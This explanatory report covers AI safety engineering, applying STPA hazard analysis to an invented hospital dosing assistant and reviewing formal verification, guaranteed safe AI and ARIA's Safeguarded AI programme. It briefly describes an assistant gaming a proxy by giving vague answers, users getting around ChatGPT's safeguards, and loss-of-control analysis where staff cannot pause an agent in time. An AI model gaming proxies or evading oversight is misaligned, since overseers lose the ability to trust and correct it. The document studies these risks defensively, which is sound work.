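Unlike valve makers, software makers usually can't show that they have reached a level by counting breakdowns. Instead, they apply stricter design and checking methods as the target level rises, a practice Khlaaf calls *production excellence*. She warns that many of these methods, including formal verification and comprehensive testing, don't carry over to machine-learned models.

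For the ward assistant, this is a reason to assign the target to an ordinary program instead of the language model. Such a program can look up the maximum dose and compare two numbers, and engineers know how to build it to a high standard. The hospital can then concentrate on proving that this small part works.

### When nothing has failed

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component of a product can fail, the effects of each failure and often its rate. This suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are *systematic*: a design mistake causes the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Khlaaf explains that measuring random failures will not uncover a design mistake, and that FMEA was meant for finding defects in individual components, not for covering the behaviour of a whole system.

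A list of possible part failures would have missed the probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, because no part had broken. According to slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, the software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, explains that the legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer received a signal that looked like touchdown and issued a command that would have been correct on the ground.

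*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) begins with commands and information instead of components. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) introduces it to engineers. The *STPA Primer* claims that the method identifies a larger set of causes than traditional techniques do, many of which involve no failure. This comparison comes from STPA's supporters, and an experienced FMEA team might well have asked about vibrating legs, although FMEA would not have prompted them to.

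On the ward, FMEA would identify a crashed server, a broken link to the patient record and a frozen screen as possible failures. The hospital needs to plan for all of these, but it also needs a method for finding dangerous situations that can arise when the server, link and screen are all working.

### STPA on the ward

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four stages of STPA for an AI audience. The details of the ward below are invented.

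The hospital first lists the possible losses: a patient may die or be injured, go without a needed drug, or have private information exposed. It then looks for hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, such as a short-staffed night with a new nurse on duty. One hazard is that the nurse sees a dose that is unsafe for her patient. Another is that she has no dose when the patient needs the drug.

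**Control structure.** Next, the hospital draws a diagram of who directs what, and what information comes back. Pharmacists maintain the drug list, a doctor prescribes, and the nurse asks questions and gives the drug. The assistant's *control action* is to display a dose, which the nurse may act on but doesn't have to. Test results and the chart of doses already given are the *feedback*.

Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a picture of the situation, which STPA calls a *process model*. The assistant's picture comes from the record, and the nurse's comes partly from the assistant. If someone updates the record late, both may have the wrong picture, much as the lander's computer did.

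**Unsafe control actions.** The hospital then asks how each control action could be dangerous if it were missing, if it were given, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. It finds at least four hazards in displaying a dose.

| Way the action can be unsafe | Hazard on the ward | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The assistant gives no answer about an urgent antibiotic, and the nurse guesses | Within ten seconds, the screen shows an answer or the fallback; the duty pharmacist answers the phone within two minutes |
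| Given | The dose is too high for a patient whose kidneys are failing | A separate program calculates the maximum from the drug list, weight and kidney test, and blocks anything higher |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant shows the next dose before a colleague has charted the last one | The assistant shows no dose until the nurse has confirmed at the bedside when the patient last had the drug |
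| Lasts too long | The nurse reads a correct dose from the screen after a new test result has made it unsafe | The screen clears the answer when the record changes, and after 15 minutes in any case |

The last hazard arises even though the model's answer is correct. At 2:00 the assistant gives the right dose for the kidney test in the record. At 2:20 a worse test result arrives. At 2:40 the nurse returns from another patient, sees the earlier dose still on her screen and gives it. Pharmacists checking the assistant's answer would mark it right, and a more accurate model would have given the same answer, so the remedy is to change the screen.

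**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the hospital asks why each unsafe action might happen. An excessive dose could appear because the model misread a table, because someone entered the patient's weight in pounds, or because the assistant was using an old copy of the drug list. The program that calculates the maximum dose catches the first error but not the other two, because it uses the same patient record and drug list. The hospital therefore also requires the record system to flag any weight that differs by more than a tenth from the last one, and the assistant to stop if its drug list is more than a day old.

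The hospital might rate stale answers 1C, an unacceptable risk, because they could kill and would cause harm occasionally. Clearing the screen might reduce the likelihood of harm to remote, but not its severity. The rating would then be 1D, and senior managers would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

Clearing the screen also introduces a hazard. If the answer vanishes while the nurse is filling a syringe, she may carry on from memory. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a guide to using STPA on machine-learning systems, gives a similar example of a check on a model's output that suppresses correct answers. Engineers who follow the guide repeat the analysis after adding safeguards. On the ward, they might require the screen to show why it has cleared and to offer a new answer with one touch.

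### What analysts have found in AI systems

AI developers have mostly looked for hazards less formally. According to Mylius, developers' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but don't describe a systematic method. A few published analyses show what a more methodical search can find.

In a 2022 paper, Khlaaf and Mishkin's team analysed Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, as a service that anyone could build on. They first tested its abilities, because a hazard analysis assumes some knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails. Codex handled relationships between two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more, and it was poor at writing programs that do several things at once. The team then searched for hazards under headings such as applications, law, security and economic effects, and defined four broad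 losses, including discriminatory harm and serious errors of judgement.

They published a simplified sample of the results. Two of the hazards were that Codex would write programs with built-in bias, such as software that assumes everyone is either male or female, and that it would respond to a programmer's buggy code with more bugs. They rated both 2B, which is unacceptable under their own rules. The listed controls included usage policies, blocked outputs and more careful selection of training data for bias, and security-checking tools and further training for bugs. With these controls, each rating fell to 2C, which is still "undesirable".

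A third hazard was that hostile groups would use Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only small, tightly specified tasks. They expected the risk to grow as models improved, and the abilities on which they based the rating have since improved. They lowered the rating to 3E after accounting for limits on use. This is odd because the change reduces the hazard's severity, while such limits would be expected to reduce its likelihood. Because the ratings weren't based on measurements, it is hard to tell whether they are wrong.

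Khlaaf later criticised the headings in this analysis as too general to lead assessors to hazards systematically, and her five categories were meant to fix that. A narrower system makes the search easier. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA for a hypothetical assistant that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. They listed everyone affected and what each person values, then defined a loss for each value. For example, the user values privacy, and colleagues value being told promptly when a meeting moves.

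This led them to a hazard that can arise without an attacker. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The assistant correctly moves the meeting, but its email to colleagues explains why. The researchers therefore required the assistant to leave private reasons out of notifications unless the user agrees, and to notify every attendee promptly. They then made both requirements precise enough for software to enforce. No email may contain information that is private from its recipient, and the assistant must send each attendee one email directly after every change.

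Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow assistant because they think the wide scope of general-purpose agents makes precise safety requirements hard to write. Their example supports this, since a calendar affects few people and almost anyone can work out what those people would object to.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the widest of these analyses, covering an organisation. It studies an imaginary AI company, modelled on developers' public documents, whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. It examines how staff might become unable to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The analysis uses STPA and two related methods, one that looks for gaps in a written plan and one that looks for trouble arising from ordinary variations in how people work.

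When the team searched for gaps, they found several powers and duties that nobody was named to hold, including the power to pause the agent and the duty to report incidents. The published material named someone who could expand the agent's use but nobody who could reduce it. Using STPA, the team found that a command to stop the agent might come too late, because the people in charge might recognise the danger but have to wait for a slow approval procedure, or because the warning might sit in a queue before it reached them. The team attributes both delays to flaws in the system's design, not to a broken component. Their study of everyday variation suggested that safeguards could weaken gradually as exceptions accumulated and reviewers had more code to check in the same number of hours.

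Testing the model alone would not have revealed these hazards. But the company is imaginary, and Carlucci's team did not confirm that the hazards occur at a real one. A name missing from a public document may only mean that the company didn't publish it.

The team used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and Mylius hopes that such models can do more of the work, but using them creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis, and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls, mixed results from different model versions, and a report emailed with errors still unresolved. A hospital that used such a tool would need to include it in the analysis too.

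### Hazards between companies

A hospital is unlikely to train its own model. One company may provide the model, another may build the assistant, and the hospital will configure it. The hospital can carry out STPA on the parts it controls but may know little about the rest.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give an example of how such an arrangement can cause harm. An employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A company database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A service from another firm reads all this and predicts a mental health crisis. The company's server sends a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file.

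Each part worked more or less as its maker designed it to. Neumann and Singh argue that most evaluations would miss the problem because they test either the model on its own or the finished application from outside. Testing the model would show that it writes a good reply to someone in crisis. Testing the application might show that it overreacts, but not which part was responsible or who should fix it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

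The ward assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model's provider trains a new version to give shorter answers because most customers prefer them. The company that built the assistant already instructs the model to keep answers under 40 words to fit a small screen. A nurse who has seen the same warnings many times sets her preferences to show doses first. The answer now ends before the warning to check the patient's kidneys, even though nobody removed that warning and each of the three can show that their own change was reasonable.

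The hospital can prevent this loss by having ordinary software display the warning outside the model's answer. Solving the general problem requires agreements between organisations. The provider has to announce changes in advance, and the builder has to disclose its instructions to the model. One named person at the hospital has to test the whole combination, because otherwise each organisation can reasonably assume that another has checked.

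### Approving the system again after a change

An analysis describes a system at one point in time. Carlucci and colleagues point out that upgrading a model can change its behaviour overnight, while the people and programs monitoring it remain adjusted to the old version. One of their requirements is that the organisation detect this mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle.

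Medical device regulators have faced a version of this problem. Manufacturers might put off useful improvements if every software update needed fresh approval, but if no update needed it, the approved product could gradually turn into a different one. Since 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

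The hospital could sort changes to the ward assistant in a similar way. Routine updates to the drug list could go ahead after two pharmacists had checked them. For a new version of the model, the hospital could repeat all its tests and run the new version alongside the old one for two weeks without showing nurses the new version's answers. Admitting children to the ward or letting the assistant order drugs would require a new hazard analysis, because both would change the envelope the old analysis relied on.

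Such a plan works best for a manufacturer that writes its own updates and can predict them. A hospital that rents a model over a network may find that the provider has changed or withdrawn it. The hospital therefore needs a contract that fixes the version and requires enough notice to test a replacement. If the provider won't agree, the hospital cannot promise that it will keep using the model it assessed.

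The setting can also change while the model stays the same. A new record system might store patients' weights differently, or the hospital might stop employing a pharmacist at night, so that the assistant's fallback no longer works. The approval rules have to cover these changes too, although the staff who make such changes may think they have nothing to do with AI.

### What a full specification contains

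Together, the envelope and the hazard analysis call for a document with at least these parts. The entries for the ward are illustrative.

| Part | What the specification must settle | Ward assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | What the system may do, and what it must leave to people | Give doses for drugs a doctor has prescribed; leave the choice of drug to the doctor |
| People affected | Everyone who could come to harm, including people who never use the system | Patients, nurses, and relatives who can see the screen |
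| Inputs | Which information the system relies on, and how recent and accurate it must be | Today's drug list; a weight in kilograms from the past week |
| Tools and permissions | What the system can read, change or set in motion | Read the drug list and the open record; change nothing |
| Misuse | How tired, hurried or ill-intentioned people may depart from the intended use | Borrowed logins; questions about a patient whose record is not open |
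| Cumulative effects at scale | Harm from many uses together, even if each one looks acceptable | One mistake in the drug list reaches every ward on the same morning; nurses get out of practice at checking doses |
| Tolerable risk | How much harm of each kind is acceptable, in what units, and who decided | No more than one dangerous dose on a screen in ten years, set by the hospital board after consulting patients |
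| Fallback | What happens at the boundary or after a failure | No dose; the drug-list entry and the pharmacist's number |
| Monitoring | Which signs would show that a hazard is growing or that the analysis missed one | Blocked doses, unanswered calls to the pharmacist, and drug errors after use of the assistant |
| Responsibilities | Who maintains each safeguard, and who can restrict or stop the system | The chief pharmacist can switch the assistant off at any hour without asking permission |
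| Re-approval | Which changes need a check, new tests or a new analysis | The plan for changes to the drug list, the model and the ward |

Cumulative effects are the easiest to overlook, because hazard analysis tends to examine one use at a time. A nurse who misreads the drug list puts one patient at risk, but if the list itself is wrong, the assistant can repeat the error to every nurse who asks. The hospital can limit the damage by keeping a log that identifies everyone who received the wrong answer, and by giving pharmacists a way to block a single drug immediately. It is harder to deal with nurses losing practice at calculating doses. The hospital might ask them to work out a sample of doses themselves each month and compare the results with those from before the assistant arrived.

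### Missed hazards and unknown frequencies

No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Carlucci's team acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods that rely on judgement, which are meant to let others examine that judgement.

Practitioners reply that a structured search leaves fewer gaps and makes some of them visible. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives scenarios a formal structure partly so that reviewers can check for missing ones. If an analyst has considered only three of the four ways displaying a dose could be unsafe, a reviewer can see the empty row. Some practical evidence comes from a trial at Google, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects in the company's services. Google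 concluded that doing the same analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

That trial was about keeping services running, and Google judged with hindsight which incidents the analysis would have prevented. It is still reasonable evidence that STPA finds faults that competent engineers have overlooked, but it can't show how many remain. A reviewer can find an empty row in a table, but if the analysts forgot that relatives can see the screen, the table has no row for relatives. The hospital can reduce the risk of such omissions by asking nurses, patients and pharmacists to review the diagram, and by treating any unexpected incident as a sign that the diagram is wrong.

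The second weakness is that nobody knows how often most AI failures occur. Khlaaf calls this an open problem and leaves estimating likelihood outside her framework. The Codex team used their own test results to guide their estimates. Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank their hazards because the operational data are not public, and estimates made without them would look more reliable than they were.

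Defence engineers reply that they have worked with this problem for decades. According to slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, relying on descriptions in words is "necessary and appropriate" under MIL-STD-882E when frequency data are missing. The software company LDRA says that, under the standard, software's reliability can't be estimated as hardware's is, so engineers instead use the severity of the possible harm and how much control the software has to determine how rigorous the design and testing must be.

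Under this scheme, restricting what a system can do reduces the work needed to justify it. A table in another set of NDIA slides puts autonomous software that could cause a catastrophe in the group that needs the most rigorous work. Software that only influences a person's decision is two groups lower, even if the possible harm is the same. The ward assistant would probably belong there, because it can't order or give a drug. But if nurses stop making the decision themselves and start copying the dose from the screen without thinking, the assistant has more control than its permissions give it, and the hospital should move it to a higher group.

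This answer works better for some hazards than for others. If a separate program blocks every dose above the maximum, the hospital has much less need to know how often the model suggests one, although it still has to trust the record and the drug list. Other errors can't be reduced to a number that software can check. The assistant might give a safe dose with a misleading explanation, which the nurse remembers and applies to her next patient. The hospital can rate the severity of that hazard, but it can only guess at the frequency in words, and it has no reliable way to block the error. It can test the model to improve the guess, or narrow the scope so that the assistant gives doses without explanations.

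## Formal specifications: stating the limits in mathematics

The hospital can test the ward assistant on 10,000 questions and still not be certain how it will answer the next one. But if engineers can write a safety requirement as mathematics, a computer can sometimes prove that the system meets it for every question a nurse could type. Engineers have used such proofs for decades on small programs and circuits. Some AI researchers want to extend them to advanced AI, an approach they call *guaranteed safe AI*.

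In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in a safety-critical system. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare present AI with bridge-building before engineers had a good theory of structures. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas later fewer than 0.4 per cent of bridges collapsed per decade.

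### World model, specification and verifier

The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *formal specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a program that works out whether the system meets the formal specification in the world the model describes, and produces a proof or numerical bound that others can check. Dalrymple and colleagues call the formal specification a "safety specification", but it is much narrower than the document the hospital is writing, which also covers fallbacks, responsibilities and re-approval.

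Suppose a computer controls the valve that mixes cold water into the hot water going from a heater to a bath. The formal specification is that water at the tap never exceeds 45 degrees. The world model contains the equations for mixing water, a tank at up to 70 degrees, and mains water between 5 and 20 degrees. The verifier proves that the valve's program keeps the tap water at or below 45 degrees for every combination of these temperatures. If the mains supply fails and only hot water comes through, the proof is still correct but no longer applies, because the world model doesn't include that event.

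In an appendix, Dalrymple's team define the parts as functions:

- A *policy*, π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A), describes how the AI behaves. Given everything the AI has observed (O) and done (A) so far, it returns a probability for each action the AI might take next.
- A world model, m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)), describes the surroundings. Given the present state of the world (S) and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation.
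- A formal specification, ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], gives each pairing of a policy with a world model a score between 0 and 1.
- A verifier, V_ψ : Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]), computes that score or narrows it to a range.

A system is "guaranteed safe" if the verifier's result, V_ψ(π, m), falls within a permitted range. The world model returns a set of distributions because some events have no agreed probability. For example, the hospital may know that the error rate in recorded weights is between one in 1,000 and one in 50, but have no grounds for choosing a figure in between. The verifier then has to account for every error rate between those two limits.

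For a rule that a system either keeps or breaks, the score can be the probability of breaking it. If engineers consider a set 𝓜 of world models and will tolerate a probability ε, the guarantee becomes:

for every m in 𝓜, Pr(violation | π, m) ≤ ε

The probability that the system violates the specification stays below a stated bound, ε, whichever of the considered world models is true. The hospital will tolerate one dangerous dose on a screen in ten years, so at 500 answers a day, ε is about one in 1.8 million per answer.

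Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much they establish. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2, and software that automatically searches for inputs that cause failures is at levels 4 and 5. The researchers think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where engineers know how much of the range of possible behaviour the search has not yet covered. Level 9 provides an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and level 10 provides a proof short enough for people to read and check.

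### A rule about doses

The hospital's hazard analysis already requires a separate program to block any dose above the drug list's maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function. For every answer *a* and every patient record *r*, the rule is:

dose(a) ≤ max(drug(a), weight(r), kidney(r))

Suppose the list allows 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and half that if the kidney test result is below 30. For a patient who weighs 62 kilograms and has a result of 25, the maximum is 5 × 62 ÷ 2 = 155 milligrams. If the language model proposes 200, the program blocks the answer.

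The engineers have to prove that the checking program calculates the maximum dose correctly for every drug, weight and test result on the list, and that no dose can reach the screen without passing through it. They don't have to prove anything about the language model. They also don't need much of a world model, because the answer, the record and the drug list are all inside the computer. The rule would hold in any world in which the computer works, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications that hold in every possible world highest on their scale for world models.

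Writing the rule this precisely exposes gaps in the English version. The program compares a number in one field of the answer, but the language model might also write "give two of the 100-milligram tablets" or "double it if the pain continues" elsewhere. The hospital could require that only the program display doses and that all other text come from sentences pharmacists have approved. This would make the assistant less flexible, but the proof would cover everything the nurse reads.

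The rule also has limits that no proof can remove. It allows a dose that is too small to work, and it can allow one that is too large if the weight is entered in pounds. If 137 kilograms is recorded instead of 62, the maximum rises to about 342 milligrams and the 200-milligram answer passes. The proof is still valid because the dose is below the maximum for the recorded weight.

### Ways to write a specification

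The simplest method is to write a narrow constraint by hand, as with the dose rule. Engineers do this routinely for robots and drones, for example by requiring that a drone stay inside a given region. But the specification covers only the dangers somebody thought to include, so it depends on the hazard analysis.

An easier way to cover more is to write the rule in plain language, such as "give no harmful advice", and have another AI model interpret it. But nobody can prove how a model whose workings are opaque will interpret "harmful". A compromise is to write the rule in logic and use neural networks to recognise the concepts in it. Engineers could then prove that the assistant shows no dose when a network classifies a question as being about a child, but the proof would not cover questions that the network misclassifies.

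Specifications can also use a *proxy*, something measurable that usually accompanies what people care about. The hospital might count how often pharmacists correct the assistant's answers. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies can fail once a system is optimised to satisfy them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. An assistant trained to reduce corrections might give vague answers, which leave pharmacists little to correct.

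Another method, *reward learning*, infers the specification from people's choices. Software looks for a scoring rule that would explain which outcomes people prefer. Several rules often explain the same choices equally well, even with unlimited data. For example, nurses who choose short answers may dislike explanations or may just be in a hurry. The result also depends heavily on what the engineers assume about how people choose, and a learned scoring rule is usually hard to read.

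A related proposal, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, treats the human and the machine as players in a game who share a goal that only the human knows. The machine does best by asking questions and accepting correction. Engineers could try to prove that the machine benefits the human, but they would still need a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, so many of the problems of reward learning remain.

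Engineers can avoid defining harm by writing a *conservative* specification, one that is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. One example from Dalrymple's team is to require that a system have no incentive to influence the outside world. That would defeat the purpose of the ward assistant, which is meant to influence what nurses do. A milder specification would allow the assistant only to display entries from the drug list unchanged, which is safer but makes it not much more useful than the list.

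The most ambitious method is to define harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition that uses a causal model, which shows what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and the *default* is the value that is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

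Suppose a patient's outcome would score 0.3 without treatment for an infection, 0.5 on half the proper dose and 0.8 on the full dose, and the assistant shows the half dose. The assistant has caused harm if the default is 0.8, the usual result of treatment, but not if it is 0.3, because the patient is better off than with no drug. Whoever chooses the default therefore decides whether underdosing counts as harm. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, which would be a lenient standard on a hospital ward. Dalrymple's team present their definition as a starting point and say that implementing it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

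### A rule about harm

Patients care less about the listed maximum than about whether the assistant's answers hurt them, so the hospital might want to prove that no answer leads to patient harm, or that the probability of harm is below ε. To do so, it would need a world model with at least three parts.

The first is a model of nurses that covers how often they skip a warning, misread a number, or guess when the assistant gives no answer. Another would describe how often, and in what way, a weight, allergy or kidney test in the records is wrong or out of date. The last would predict how a particular patient will respond to a particular dose, given all their other drugs and illnesses. Dalrymple and colleagues list a medical diagnosis system among possible applications of their approach, with a world model that includes "a model of the human body", but nobody has a model of the body that could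 support such a proof.

For people, they suggest listing possible behaviours without assigning probabilities and having the verifier check every one. This works where physics limits what people can do. For example, a car's designers can allow for a pedestrian who steps in any direction at up to running speed. On the ward, a nurse could misread the screen and give ten times the dose, so if the list includes everything she could do, almost no answer is safe. If the engineers include only nurses who give exactly the displayed dose to the right patient, the proof is easier but depends on an assumption that the hospital knows is sometimes false.

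Dalrymple and colleagues discuss almost the same problem, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that rule would need a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. It also wouldn't help the patient whose weight is in pounds, because the assistant would believe its answer was safe.

Between the two rules are others that protect patients better than the dose rule and need a smaller world model than the harm rule.

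| Rule | What the world model has to describe | Prospects for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| No displayed dose exceeds the listed maximum | Almost nothing outside the software | Good, for every input |
| The screen clears within a second of a change to the record | Delays in the hospital's network and record system | Good, if engineers can put a limit on the delays |
| No patient receives more than the daily maximum | Every dose that nurses give, including those they forget to chart | Poor, unless a locked drug cabinet enforces the same limit |
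| No answer leads to patient harm | Nurses, records and disease | None with present models |

Engineers can sometimes change part of the world instead of modelling it. If nurses can get the drug only from a cabinet that counts doses for each patient, the engineers no longer need to predict how reliably nurses keep the chart. They still have to assume that the drug goes to the patient whose name the nurse selected.

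### What engineers have proved

The best-known example in software is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. In 2009 its developers reported a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what a formal description of the kernel requires. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a few hundred lines of lower-level code were correct. Ammann cites HACMS, a later American military research programme in which verified components including seL4 withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. She adds that the work needed for such proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

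Chip designers face the same limit. In 2023 one group reported a proof that a circuit divides numbers correctly. The proof took a computer 7.5 hours after the engineers had split the problem into smaller pieces. For larger parts of a chip, designers still rely on simulations with random inputs.

Proofs about neural networks have covered much smaller systems than language models. In 2017 a team led by Guy Katz, then at Stanford University, studied networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, and today's language models are millions of times larger. The team proved, for instance, that the networks they checked never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. This proof covers only the advice, and proving that the aircraft don't collide would require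 a model of both aircraft.

Some researchers try to replace a network with something easier to verify. Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, described what he called a toy example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. Software extracted the method a network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it as ordinary program code. A verification tool then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

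The *neural certificate* is a promising technique for controllers that act on physical machinery. Engineers train a second network to assign a number to every state of the system, like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches a safe resting state, the system has to end up there. Finding a function that does this is hard, but checking one is much easier, so the checker can be a small program that people trust even if they don't trust the AI that found the function.

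However, according to Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, current methods for building such checks into training either need an accurate model of whatever affects safety, need complete knowledge of how the surroundings behave, or don't scale to large problems. He imagines a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its learned world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants verifiers to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has more data, but his paper is a research agenda and reports no measurements.

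### Proofs about symbols and claims about the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to establish that internal bugs would not make the Perseverance rover's landing software fail on Mars. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or what would happen if a transistor broke. By one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so flawless code would leave the other 80 per cent. He adds that the tools structural engineers use for bridges also produce estimates, which nobody calls guarantees.

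Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good defence of world models, because a regulator or a rival can challenge a written assumption, but a weaker defence of the word "guaranteed". A hospital manager who hears that the assistant has been proved safe may never ask about the assumptions, whereas one who reads test results is more likely to expect exceptions.

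They also say engineers should include the chance of error in the guarantee. If a proof covers *n* steps, and the probability that the world model is wrong is at most δ at each step, the probability that the system meets the specification throughout is at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. Suppose the hospital's model of the ward is wrong for at most one answer in a million. Over ten years and 1.825 million answers, the formula gives only 0.16. The actual probability may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a broken rule, but the hospital can't guarantee more than 16 per cent. To guarantee 99 per cent, it would need a model that is wrong for at most one answer in about 180 million.

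**Biology.** Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, engineers would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The simulation of a body would also need accurate starting data. A multi-year project at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain. A speaker in another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that such proofs would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

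One commenter on Dickson's essay called this a straw man, because Dalrymple's team had proposed something narrower, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Their paper contains both ideas. A machine that refuses every sequence on a list resembles the dose rule, and engineers could plausibly verify it. But the paper also describes a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. That resembles the harm rule, and Dickson's objection to it stands. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

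Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, replied in the comments below the essay that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He wants an untrusted AI to supply each design or action with a proof that a trusted program can check with little computation. This also answers part of Young's argument in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of a system verifying the meaning of its own output are *NP-complete*. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly as the problem grows, but engineers can often choose designs that avoid the hardest cases. The later discussion of whether any scope can hold covers undecidability, the stronger result that no program can settle certain questions about all programs.

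Another commenter accepted that engineers can prove what a program does, but doubted that they can prove it does no damage elsewhere. A program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way every other system could go wrong. Omohundro's reply to a different question suggests a partial answer: he said he is focused on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks. Under that approach, the database's owner would verify the database. This would protect the systems that people rebuild this way, but it would be little help to a patient.

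Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to seize control from humans would have to make complicated plans that reliably work. If such plans are possible, they say, so are sufficiently accurate world models. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that people could understand such a model or obtain it before the AI did. The argument also doesn't apply to harm that requires no planning, such as a nurse copying a wrong dose.

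**Checks during use.** The reply most useful to the hospital is to keep checking the world model after release. Dalrymple and colleagues want software to compare it with events while the system runs, and to switch to a backup if the two don't match. Engineers can also limit a proof to a short period, so they only have to predict the near future, and renew it if the assumptions still hold. If the hospital's model assumes the record system reports a new test result within a minute, a monitor can time every result and switch to the backup when one is late. The monitor cannot detect an error that leaves no trace in the data, such as a wrong but plausible patient weight.

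Dickson also objects that, even with a perfect proof, someone who uses an AI product over the internet cannot tell whether the proof applies to the system they are using. Ammann also treats this as an open problem. The hospital can largely avoid it for the dose rule by running the checking program on its own computers. The supplier could then replace the language model without affecting the proof, although the new model might still be worse in ways the rule doesn't cover.

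### ARIA's change of direction

The largest practical test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its first plan, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. The agency hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

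The change began in late 2025, when the agency cancelled a competition for a team to train specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million intended for machine-learning work to tools that help AI agents write specifications and proofs. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the plan turns first to cybersecurity.

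ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason. The first plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and the agency now considers that assumption false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally powerful model without one. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but the existing projects will run to completion.

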